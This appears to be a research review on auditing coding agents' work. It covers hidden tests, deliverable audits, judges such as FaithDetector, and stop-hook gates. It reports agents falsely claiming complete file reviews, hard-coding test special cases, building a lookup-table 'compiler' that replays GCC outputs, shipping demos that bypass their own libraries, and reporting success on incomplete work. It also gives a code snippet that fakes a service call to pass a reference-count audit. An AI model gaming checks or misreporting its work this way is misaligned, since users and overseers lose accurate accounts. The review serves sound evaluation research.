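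Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. In 774 of these (67.9%), the agent failed to touch at least one file. A model judge then read each agent's final message and saved report, together with the coverage results, and sorted the 774 runs:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It had not covered everything | 152 | 19.6% |

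Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The coverage figure depends only on the logs, but this total also depends on how the judge interprets the wording.

The check is lenient because it counts a file as read if the agent has read a single line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. The check can therefore disprove a claim to have read every file but can't confirm one. It also needs a complete log, because some agents delegate reading to subagents, which are additional copies of a model that work on part of the task. An audit that left out the subagents' commands would wrongly flag the main agent's claim as false.

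The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

The method would be easy to apply to other work. If an agent said it had read every file of the original React table before rebuilding it in Angular, an auditor could check the log for a unique line from each file.

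### When the record alone gives the wrong verdict

The checks on the agent's actions can correctly identify what it did and still lead to a false accusation. In the first experiment, Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks in which two tests contradicted each other. In the first 12 runs, the instructions did not forbid editing the tests. A label based only on the recorded actions marked nine of these runs as false reports of completion, because the agent had edited one of the tests and then said it was done.

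All nine agents had disclosed the edit in their reports, so the users would have known about it and could have rejected it. One agent wrote that it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". The record of the edit was accurate, but it would have been wrong to call these reports lies.

"Fixed a typo" is a debatable description. The two tests required different results for the same input, so one of them had to be wrong, but the agent had no way to know which. A Claude model judged whether each report disclosed the edit, and no simple rule could have replaced it. The experiment was small and used a weak model and simple tasks, so it shows that this kind of error can happen but not how often.

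The instructions made a large difference. When Ghosh forbade changes to the tests and asked the agent to say if they couldn't all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs. In later experiments with Claude models, Ghosh asked for a final report covering what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 cheating agents then named the special case in their code. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheats. An auditor who asks for a report may therefore learn something that the diff wouldn't make obvious.

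In Ghosh's comparison, a keyword search of the final reports missed these admissions and found none of the 55 cheats, while a model judge that read the same reports found all 55. A rule might look for the word "hard-coded", but an agent can describe the same thing in many other ways. A deterministic audit is safer if it reports that the agent edited a test and leaves the question of honesty to someone who reads the report.

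A fixed format can reduce the amount of reading. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion name the version it refers to, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. For the sort service, the main facts might look like this:

```yaml
commit: 9be2f07
tests:
  command: npm test
  passed: 28
files_changed: [sort.ts, sort.test.ts]
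not_verified: [sorting by date]
```

A program can check the first three entries against the repository and a new test run. It can't determine whether the last entry is complete, but a user can see at once that nobody has checked sorting by date. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports improve users' decisions.

### A model that compares the report with the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra, to check reports written in ordinary prose. It picks out the claims in a report that it can check, compares each with the log of the preceding work, and gives a verdict with the evidence and a reason. The 11 subtypes of unfaithful claims guide what it looks for. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

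They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports, using the human labels as the right answers:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

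F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Most of the improvement comes from recall. The baseline missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims, and FaithDetector missed 13%. The comparison doesn't show whether the list of subtypes or some other part of the procedure caused the improvement.

FaithDetector can check claims that would be awkward to write as fixed rules. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but its code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, which the baseline missed. A fixed rule could catch this only if someone had already defined infinite scroll in terms of code.

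FaithDetector also made mistakes that a simple program would avoid. An agent reported that installing a project's packages had generated `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, which normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. A program with access to the delivered folder could have checked for it in milliseconds.

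## What hidden tests and audits each catch

Hidden tests and a deliverable audit can give opposite results for the same work. In the Microsoft study, most runs with near-perfect hidden-test scores produced libraries with unused or missing parts, while the runs with much lower scores produced libraries with working code for nearly everything the audit checks.

### Scores and verdicts in the Microsoft study

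The table shows Ma and colleagues' published results. Its last three columns show the number of verdicts of each kind on four subsystems in three runs, so these add up to 12 in each row.

| Condition | Agent | Tests passed, of 222 | In use | Unused | Missing |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No test access | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| No test access | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
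| In-loop tests, cautionary prompt | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| In-loop tests, cautionary prompt | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| In-loop tests, looser prompt | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| In-loop tests, looser prompt | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that differed from the React original in many details, and each run failed between 33 and 74 tests. The unit tests they wrote didn't cover clicks, drags or key presses. In its third run, which failed 33 tests, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic".

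With in-loop tests, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222 out of 222, but seven of those eleven had at least one unused or missing subsystem. Of the 48 verdicts, 28 are "in use", 12 are "unused" and eight are "missing". Readers can't tell from the scores which runs have unused or missing subsystems. For example, Claude and GPT both passed all 222 tests in their first runs with the looser prompt, but Claude's demo uses its library for all four subsystems, while GPT's uses its library only for grid navigation.

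Unused or missing subsystems were more common with GPT, which had them in five of its six runs with in-loop tests, under both prompts. Claude had them in two of six, both with the looser prompt. Grid navigation was the exception for both agents, and ten of the eleven demos they delivered in these runs use the library for it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the structure of the React code may be the reason, though they have not tested this. The navigation code gives the application an event handler to attach, while the selection and sorting code gives it an object that holds state.

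GPT's second run with the looser prompt (c9-R2) is the most extreme case. It has no library directory, yet it passed 221 tests, 32 more than the best run without test access. In its closing message, the agent listed "standalone table primitives", sorting, selection and resizing among its deliverables. It also reported 222 passing tests, one more than the researchers counted. The same discrepancy occurred in GPT's third run with that prompt. A timing-dependent test could explain it, so a difference of one test shouldn't be given much weight.

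GPT's third run with the cautionary prompt (c3-R3) had access to the tests but never ran them. The agent opened the test command's help page once, wrote a library, reviewed it and finished after about nine minutes. The run scored 161, within the range of the runs without access, and all four of its verdicts were "in use". Ma and colleagues conclude that agents bypass the library when they run the tests, not merely when the tests are available. One run is weak evidence for this, especially since it had no demo in which the agent could have bypassed the library.

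### How strong the evidence is

The comparison between agents with and without test access is weaker than it appears in the table. In the six runs without access, the researchers' own host applications, each 1,240 to 3,392 lines long, called the libraries. The "in use" verdicts therefore partly reflect the researchers' code, and an "unused" verdict was impossible. These verdicts show that the libraries contained code an application could use, but not that the agents would have used it.

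The 12 unused subsystems are harder to explain because only the agents with in-loop tests had to build a demo, which they needed to run the tests. Access to the tests may have led these agents to bypass their libraries, or agents may often do so whenever they write a demo. Ma and colleagues argue that the demo is not a confound, because a library always needs an application to show it and a capable agent should know this. That is a good reason to expect agents to use their own libraries, but it doesn't show whether the tests or the demo led them not to. Asking some agents for both a library and a demo, without giving them the tests, would distinguish the two explanations.

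Claude's second run without test access may already offer some evidence. Its closing message describes a demo application with sorting and selection, although the study reports that none of these six runs shipped a demo. Presumably the application lacked the pages that the tests open. Auditing the application could show whether an agent that had never seen the tests used its own library.

Agents with in-loop tests also received a read-only copy of the React table's Storybook, which showed them every page the tests would open, so the conditions differed in more than test access.

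The hosts also affected the scores. Correcting one host's keyboard navigation lowered the score of GPT's first run without test access from 170 to 148. After the same check on all six hosts, the estimated remaining error was one to eight tests per run. Adding eight tests to the best score without test access would raise it only to 197, so errors of this size can't explain the gap between the conditions.

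They could still change individual verdicts. Changing the doubtful grid-navigation verdict for Claude's first run (c0-R1) to "missing" would leave 23 of the 24 verdicts for these runs as "in use".

With one task and three runs of each agent in each condition, the study is too small to establish differences between the prompts or the agents. Two of Claude's six runs had the problem, both under the looser prompt. If the prompt made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in five, because three of the 15 possible pairs of runs fall entirely under that prompt. GPT had five of the seven problem runs among the 12 total. If both agents were equally prone to the problem, GPT would have at least five of the seven about 12% of the time.

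Ma and colleagues defend their small number of runs by saying that they aimed to show that the problem exists and how it arises, not to measure how common it is. They compare their work to software engineering case studies and to experiments that established a single fact about language models, such as that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They also controlled the conditions closely, and no run hit a time limit or crashed.

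This defence works for the main claim, because a single run that passes 221 tests without delivering a library is enough to show that the test score doesn't establish whether the agent delivered one. The defence doesn't work for causal claims, such as those about the effect of running the tests, because they depend on comparisons between small groups.

### Integrity or competence

Ma and colleagues also consider whether bypassing the library is a failure of integrity or of competence. It would be a failure of integrity if the agent knew that passing the tests wasn't the goal and settled for it anyway, and of competence if the agent didn't know that a demo is supposed to use the library.

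Some of the agents' working notes support the first reading. In its third run with the looser prompt, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". It delivered a 727-line library file that draws the table but keeps no selection, sorting or resizing state. According to Ma and colleagues, the closing messages support the second reading, because agents described complete libraries they had not delivered and seemed unaware of the gap.

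Neither kind of evidence is strong. In its second run with the cautionary prompt, Claude planned to make every page match "the test names exactly" and later looked for the minimum implementation the tests required, but its demo still used the library for all four subsystems. So an agent can write about the tests this way and still deliver what the user asked for. An agent might also write an inaccurate closing message whether or not it had noticed the gap. The researchers could read only summaries of the agents' reasoning because the model providers encrypt the rest.

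An audit can report that a library is unused without establishing why, but the reason could affect the remedy. If agents don't know the convention, one more sentence in the task file might be enough. If they know it but put the test score first, that sentence might not help, and someone would have to check the demo's imports.

### Four combinations of results

The table sorts all 18 runs by their test scores and by the published audit verdicts. A score of 221 or 222 counts as a pass because a single test may be unreliable.

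| | All four subsystems in use | At least one unused or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **221 or 222 tests passed** | 4 runs. In Claude c3-R1, all 222 tests pass and the demo uses the library throughout. | 7 runs. In GPT c9-R1, all 222 tests pass, but selection, sorting and resizing are unused. |
| **Fewer than 221 passed** | 7 runs. In Claude c0-R3, the library has code for all four subsystems but fails 33 tests. | None as published. Claude c0-R1 belongs here if its grid navigation counts as missing. |

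Each combination requires different work. Claude's c0-R3 needs ordinary debugging, and the names of the 33 failed tests show where to start. GPT's c9-R1 has no failed tests, but someone has to connect three services to the demo and may then find bugs in them, because no test has run their code. Only the four runs in the first box pass both the tests and the audit.

Requiring a perfect score wouldn't replace the audit, because four of the seven runs in the second box passed all 222 tests. It would reject the other three, but only because each failed a single test.

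Hidden tests might not help either. If they ran on the same demo, a demo with its own correct sorting code would pass them even if the library were empty. To test the library, someone has to write an application or unit tests that call it directly.

The last box is nearly empty in this study but not in general. The MiniMax projects in *ICAE-Bench* that lacked the required test script belong there because they both failed a presence check and couldn't run the test cases.

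### Defects that appear only when the code runs

The opposite problem occurs when every requested part exists and is in use but doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can run one set of visible tests as it works, each covering a single feature. A second set, which the agent can neither read nor run, tests the same features in combination without adding requirements. A reference program passes both sets.

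In one task, the agent had to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and saved their outputs in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" hashes the program it receives, looks up the saved output and generates code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

This compiler would pass most of the checks in a deliverable audit. The file exists, parses and contains thousands of lines, and the tests call it. It would also pass an ablation check, because disabling the lookup would make the visible tests fail. A rule against long tables of constants might flag the code, but many legitimate programs contain such tables. The held-out tests exposed the problem because they used programs that weren't in the table.

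Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The agent was working inside AIDE, a search program that keeps several versions of the code and continues from the one with the best score on the visible tests. AIDE therefore selected the lookup table over the compiler.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent implemented each feature separately and the features failed in combination. In one SQL database, the code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A query that joined employees with their departments and grouped them by a department column failed because the grouping code didn't recognise columns from the joined table. An audit that looked for these features would have found all of them working and in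 use.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The term suggests intent, but a gap alone doesn't establish it. Combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an honest but limited agent will also have a gap.

When agents were given visible tests that combined features, the average gap on the SQL task fell from 35 percentage points to nine, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points. The SQL figures are rough because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

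*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in the checks that agents write for themselves. In each of 51 tasks, an agent receives a research paper, its code and an empty virtual machine, and has to install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden program then runs a short version of the experiment and checks the results.

One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own package and used a toy model to write a smoke test, a quick check that the basics work. The test passed, and the agent reported success. The hidden check ran the paper's training script on 64 examples for three steps and stopped with an error because the script needed a missing package that the agent's test had never used.

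Across five models, all since superseded, 181 of 255 attempts failed. In 102 of these failures the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. All 12 of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures of this kind followed a substantial check, such as running a script or training command from the project, but the checks were weaker than the task required or tested the wrong thing.

The hidden program has two layers of fixed rules. The first searches the logs for common problems, such as missing packages, failed compilation and crashes, and caught 82 of the failures. The other 99 passed it but failed the second layer, which checks for results specific to the experiment. For AdaLoRA, one requirement is a new, non-empty file called `rank_pattern.json`. This presence check is much stronger than looking for a source file, because the file must appear during the run and the part of the method under test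 creates it.

### What hidden tests miss

Even large test suites written by experts can leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes all 900-plus programs in a well-known test suite for GCC. On Zhao and colleagues' own compiler tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

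Almost all the failures involved invalid programs. A C compiler should reject a program that passes three values to a function with two parameters, or that contains a `break` outside a loop. Claude's C Compiler accepted both. The GCC suite contains only valid programs, so it could not have exposed these failures. The 83.3% may overstate the compiler's performance, since about half of the held-out tests came from the GCC suite.

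In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps on AtCoder, a programming contest site that judges each entry with hidden tests. They collected 20,375 human-written C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems. For each problem, they gave a coding agent the problem statement and one correct solution and asked it to write inputs that would expose faulty programs. The agent saw neither the official tests nor the programs being checked.

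With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, this exposed 589 wrong programs that the official hidden tests had accepted, or 2.9% of the sample. Adding four more agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. These programs are short answers to contest problems, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger software. The results show that hidden tests can accept wrong programs even when each problem is small and precisely defined.

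The researchers had to discard many apparent finds. Codex's inputs initially produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers determined the correct outputs by comparing eight accepted solutions, but a vote among more solutions overturned the result in 125 cases, 123 of them from one problem. Another 15 failures were due to rounding differences. Across all five agents, the researchers also dropped 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem statement didn't allow. People later reviewed a sample of 203 confirmed finds and overturned none.

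The official tests were still better overall. When Xie and colleagues reran them on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the bugs, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. Each set caught faulty programs that the other missed, so using both would be better than using either alone.

The failure rate that *TestJack* found in coding agents' solutions was much higher, at 34.4% overall, but it varied widely between benchmarks:

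| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Failed a further test | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the failures, so the overall figure mostly reflects that one benchmark. Its developers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

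In one SWE-bench Pro case, a deliverable was missing. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of each album's image files, and the request required a new database column for the file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code that finds the images and added a field for the paths, but it didn't write the migration, the script that adds the column to the database. The solution still passed because the only official test that counted checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`, which doesn't involve the database.

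A checklist with the item "a migration adds the image column" would have caught this without running any code. Navidrome's own database tests also fail on the solution with a missing-column error, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

In another case, neither the official tests nor a presence check would have found the defect. Open Library, an online book catalogue, needed a function that moves readers' notes from one record to another and counts the notes it can't move. GPT-5.6 Sol's code reports one failure however many there are. The official test misses this because it includes only one note that can't be moved, and a presence check would pass because the function exists and the program uses it. Only a test with at least two such notes would reveal the mistake.

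Additional tests can also be unfair. In one DeepSWE task, a monitoring program must report a service as recovered after two successful checks in a row. The prompt doesn't say whether the counter in that report should show 2 or go back to 0. The reference solution resets it, but all seven solutions that had passed the official tests show 2, so a test based on the reference solution would fail all seven. Yao and colleagues don't count such failures if the prompt never states the requirement and most of the models left it out.

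Yao and colleagues' results show that these judgments matter. To save money, they also tried a version that examines a few solutions per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. This version rejected 1,863 solutions from three of the benchmarks, and the full procedure had rejected only about half of them. They attribute most of the disagreement to vague prompts.

### Combining the results

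The simplest way to combine several checks is to require all of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It from Here*, do this in a benchmark where agents take over an unfinished project, read its history and carry out the next request. The work counts as a complete delivery only if it passes three checks:

complete = build ∧ target ∧ regression

The symbol ∧ means "and". The build check establishes that the project still builds or that its files are valid, the target check that the agent made the requested change, and the regression check that earlier requirements still hold. The researchers also report each pass rate separately. These are the averages for six combinations of model and harness on 37 requests:

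| What the agent received | Build | Target | Regression | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The project's full history and the request | 58.56% | 6.31% | 51.35% | 4.95% |
| A correct list of the requirements | 96.40% | 9.01% | 90.99% | 8.11% |

Unlike the last column alone, the separate rates show that the correct list helped agents keep the project working but hardly improved their ability to make the requested change. With only 37 requests from seven projects, each request changes a model's rate by 2.7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

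Averaging the three checks would be misleading. The second row would score 65%, although agents completed only 8% of the requests. The benchmark includes only projects that pass the build and regression checks at the start, so an agent that returned a project unchanged would score two thirds. Given the correct list, Claude Sonnet 5 passed every build and regression check but no target check, so it would average 67% without completing any requests.

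An average would cause a similar problem in the Microsoft study. Suppose an evaluator averaged the share of tests passed with the share of subsystems in use. Claude's second run with the looser prompt passed every test but left one subsystem unused, so it would score 87.5%. GPT's second run without test access failed 56 tests but had all four subsystems in use, so it would score 87.4%. Claude's run needs one service connected to its demo. GPT's run needs debugging across dozens of behaviours, which would take weeks or minutes depending on who does it.

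Requiring every check to pass avoids this, but then one mistaken check is enough to reject sound work. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 2% of sound work, and the mistakes are independent, requiring all ten rejects about 18% of it (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An evaluator should therefore require only the checks for things the user asked for, and just report the results of the rest.

Subtracting one pass rate from the other also loses information. In *SpecBench*, a compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero, the same as a perfect compiler's. The gap is therefore useful only when reported with both pass rates.

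For a library like the one in the Microsoft study, it makes sense to report the test score and the four verdicts separately, and to accept the work only if both are satisfactory. A developer can then see what to repair, and a high test score can't make up for a missing library.

Some checks will have no result. Wang and colleagues count a missing deliverable as a failure, but if the checking program breaks, they leave the result pending until they fix the program. The same distinction would improve the entry for GPT's third run with the cautionary prompt. The agent wrote no demo, so the audit could report that the library has code for all four subsystems, but that it is unknown whether the agent would have used that code.

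## Using the audit as a condition for finishing

An audit becomes a gate when work must pass it to count as finished. Errors in the audit then matter more, because they can let incomplete work through or send an agent back to repair something that was already correct.

### Where to run the audit

The safest time to run an audit is after the work has ended, purely as a measurement. Ma and colleagues used theirs this way. No agent saw a verdict, so the verdicts couldn't change what the agents built.

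A merge gate runs when the agent proposes its change. *dunnit* supplies a configuration for GitHub's automation service that compares the proposal with the project's main branch and reports a failure if the work doesn't meet the contract. After a failure, someone has to repair the work or restart the agent.

A stop hook runs inside the agent's loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a user's own commands, called hooks, at fixed points in a session. *dunnit* uses the hook that runs when the agent is about to stop:

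```
dunnit verify >&2 || exit 2
```

If the work fails the audit, the hook returns exit code 2, which prevents the agent from stopping. The agent receives the findings with a hint for each failure, such as "Remove the skip/xfail marker and fix the code so the test passes."

The hook can also block an agent for the wrong reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, the stop event occurs once per turn, not once per task. A contract that requires a changed file would therefore block an agent that had only answered a question. A misspelt setting in dod.yaml would also block the agent, because the hook turns every kind of error into exit code 2. The agent couldn't fix the setting, because the contract forbids it to edit dod.yaml.

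*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. Its gates return one of three verdicts: pass, reject or incapacity. Incapacity means that someone called the gate incorrectly, or that a file the agent may not edit is missing or unreadable. The run then stops, because another attempt can't help. If one of the agent's own files is empty or malformed, the gate must still pass or reject the work, and a rejection gives the agent another attempt. Under this rule, the misspelt setting would end the run and alert a person.

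A loop also needs a limit, or an agent that can't satisfy the gate will keep trying. Anthropic's documentation describes a field called `stop_hook_active`, which a hook can check to avoid an endless loop. *dunnit*'s one-line command doesn't check it, though newer versions of Claude Code end the turn with a warning after eight consecutive blocks. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a system with a stricter limit, which ends the run as a failure after three consecutive replies without a tool call or a successful check. When the system creates a file of formal mathematics, the file must exist, compile and contain no unfinished markers, and a language model must agree that it meets the goal. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback.

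An agent that reaches such a limit stops with its work incomplete. A project with a stop hook therefore also needs a merge gate.

### False accepts and false rejects

Bhardwaj and colleagues define two error rates for a gate:

- the false-accept rate, α = P(pass | the work is defective)
- the false-reject rate, β = P(reject | the work is sound)

Both are necessary, because a gate that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero.

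Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Agents make 1,000 deliveries, of which 200 are incomplete, and the gate has 30% false accepts and 5% false rejects:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incomplete | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Sound | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Of the 820 accepted deliveries, 60 (7.3%) are incomplete. Of the 180 rejected ones, 40 (22%) are sound. These shares depend on the agents as well as the gate, so a gate that is useful with one model may mostly waste time with a better one. If the agents improved until only 20 deliveries in 1,000 were incomplete, the same gate would reject 14 of those and 49 sound ones, so 78% of its rejections would be mistakes.

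Suppose the original 1,000 deliveries must also pass a second gate that wrongly accepts 25% of incomplete deliveries. If the two gates' errors are independent, 15 of the 60 incomplete deliveries that pass the first gate also pass the second. If the errors overlap as much as possible, 50 pass both, which is every incomplete delivery the second gate would accept on its own. If the gates never wrongly accept the same delivery, none pass both. Adding a gate that checks something different, such as hidden tests alongside a reference count, is therefore better than adding another version of the same check.

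Overlap is a particular risk if the same language model writes both gates, or writes both the gate and the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which one instance of a model handed work to another. In 90% of the cases where either instance failed, both did. They haven't yet measured the overlap between a model's work and the gates it writes.

They also prove that no second gate can raise the false-accept rate if work must pass both gates. Every delivery that passes the pair has passed the original gate, so the pair can't accept anything new. For the same reason, the false-reject rate can't fall. This makes it fairly safe to add a language model as a judge. Even if someone tricks the model into approving bad work, the work still has to pass the fixed rules.

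The proof compares gates on the same set of deliveries, but a stop hook lets the agent submit new ones. If each of *m* attempts is defective and has an independent chance α of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − α)^m

With α at 30%, incomplete work has a 66% chance of passing within three attempts. If the agents in the illustration never completed the 200 deliveries but changed them each time, about 131 would eventually pass, compared with 60 after one attempt. Resubmitting unchanged work to a deterministic gate doesn't help, so the risk comes from new versions that are still incomplete but happen to avoid the rule.

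### Measuring a gate's errors

Ordinary use doesn't reveal the false-accept rate, because a false accept looks like a success. To measure the rate, someone has to run the gate on work known to be defective. If the gate's author invents the defects, the gate will probably catch them already.

Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore adapt mutation testing, with the gate as the thing under test:

1. Start with work that the gate has accepted.
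2. Damage it with a program that has no access to the gate's code, for example by emptying a file.
3. Label the result as defective according to the type of damage, before running the gate.
4. Run the gate and count how many defective versions pass.

Harmless edits measure false rejects in the same way. Automatically damaging one file can't easily break a relationship between files, such as a test's required import of a certain module. For these cases, five coding agents wrote 38 defective versions after reading the task's stated purpose but not the gate's code.

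Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this on their own collection of tasks, which ranges from bug fixes to legal documents, and found 47 defects in the gates. One gate required a ledger's debits to equal its credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction.

After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 defective versions and rejected none of 62 harmless edits. Without changing the gates further, the researchers then tried a new type of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving documents with headings and no text, and functions that contained only `pass`. This time the gates accepted 14 of 60 defective versions (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14% to 35%) and again rejected no harmless edits, out of 35. The earlier zero showed only that more tests with the old types of damage would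 not find further faults in the gates.

Versions can also be mislabelled as defective. The new damage at first produced 21 apparent false accepts among 67 versions, but seven of the 21 were not defective. For example, one task required tests without fixed delays, and a test with an empty body meets that requirement. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed only the versions that the gates had accepted, so a mislabelled version that a gate rejected would still count as a correct rejection.

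The 23.3% applies to these gates and this damage, not to the mistakes agents make in practice. The method would still suit the Microsoft audit. A tester could take a delivery in which the demo uses the library throughout, empty a service's methods or copy its sorting code into the demo, and see whether the audit's verdict changes.

### A guarantee against false success

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, proves that under certain assumptions an agent gated by checks can never falsely report success. In this system, a language model turns the user's goal into a plan of steps, each with a check that a program can run. An agent then works through the plan, and the system reports "done" only at the end of a path on which every check has passed.

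Let *G* be the goal, and let *g*₁ to *g*ₙ be the conditions that the checks are meant to establish. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Gate soundness: if a check passes, its condition holds. The check may still fail when the condition holds.
- Floor enforcement: the system can report "done" only if every check on the path actually ran and passed.
- Plan coverage: the conditions together imply the goal, or (*g*₁ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ … ∧ *g*ₙ) ⇒ *G*.

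If the system reports "done", floor enforcement implies that every check passed. Gate soundness then implies that every condition holds, and plan coverage implies that the goal holds too. A check that wrongly fails can only make the system stall.

Plan coverage matters most of the three assumptions, because running the checks carefully can't make up for a check that is missing from the plan. The other two assumptions concern the program, and a developer can make them true by writing simple checks and testing the code that runs them. The narrower a check's condition, the easier it is to make the check sound. For example, the ledger gate is sound if its condition is just "debits equal credits", because an empty ledger does balance, but meeting that condition doesn't show that the ledger is correct. Similarly, all 222 tests in the Microsoft study can be accurate for the demo without showing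 that a library exists.

The failures in Deng's early trials were of this kind. In one, the user asked for a file called `hello.py`, but the plan's checks referred to `hellopy.py`. In another, the goal was a function that rejects several kinds of dangerous file path, including absolute paths and symbolic links. The plan reduced this to a single check that the function raises an error, and the agent passed it with a one-line test. In both cases, the agent met every condition in the plan without achieving the goal.

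Deng responded with a 61-line script that compares the wording of the goal and the plan before work starts. For instance, every Python filename in the goal must appear in the plan's checks or its definition of done. The script caught all three false successes from those trials. It can't determine whether the checks cover the goal's meaning, so a language model also reviews plans that pass.

The main experiment used 20 small tasks with hidden traps and 50 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. Three models tried each task five times, with a limit of ten minutes per run. Deng compared the system with Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own failures and tries again, and StateFlow, which also divides work into steps but doesn't require a passing check before it reports success. Each system had 1,050 runs:

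| Outcome | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctly reported success | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Falsely reported success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Succeeded without reporting it | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stalled | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False share of success reports | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(Deng's own table lists 85 correct successes for Goal-Autopilot, but the outcomes add up to 1,050 only if the number is 80, which also matches the success rates in the text.)

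Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of its runs, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow. Much of the difference arises because it seldom reported success. When it did, it was wrong 11% of the time, still far less often than the others. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved no tasks in 750 runs, and all five of its success reports were false.

In 866 of the 928 stalls, the plan review stopped the run before the agent did any work. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the gates from the effect of refusing to start. The review is also too strict. In a pilot of 35 runs, it blocked seven that would have produced correct work. A team that leaves agents running overnight may prefer a stall to a false success, but StateFlow correctly reported success more than three times as often.

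### When the agent can see the audit

An agent that receives a rejection can finish the work or change just enough to satisfy the rule. Suppose the audit reports that the demo never calls the library's selection service. The agent could replace the demo's own selection code with calls to the service, or it could write this:

```typescript
toggleRow(id: string): void {
  this.selectionService.toggleRow(id);  // result never used
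  this.selectedRows = toggle(this.selectedRows, id);
}
```

The reference count is now above zero and the verdict changes to "in use", but ablation would show that the page still displays the demo's own `selectedRows`.

The Microsoft study offers only indirect evidence about which response is more likely, because agents did not see the audit in any run. With hidden tests in the loop, agents often passed them while leaving the library unused or missing, so they might treat a visible audit the same way. A visible audit could work better than the tests, though, because it checks for what those agents left out, and connecting a finished service may be no harder than faking a call to it.

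Ma and colleagues propose four conditions between no access and full access to the tests, and have tried none of them. They name the conditions without describing them in detail, but the likely meanings are:

- rate-limited: the agent can run the tests only a certain number of times
- counts only: the agent learns how many tests passed, but not which
- structural pre-gate: the work must pass a check of its structure before the tests will run
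- end-only verdict: the agent gets one result, after it has finished

The structural pre-gate would be the most direct test of how agents respond to an audit. If the demos then used their libraries, and ablation confirmed that they did, showing agents the audit would be worthwhile.

### The case for feedback

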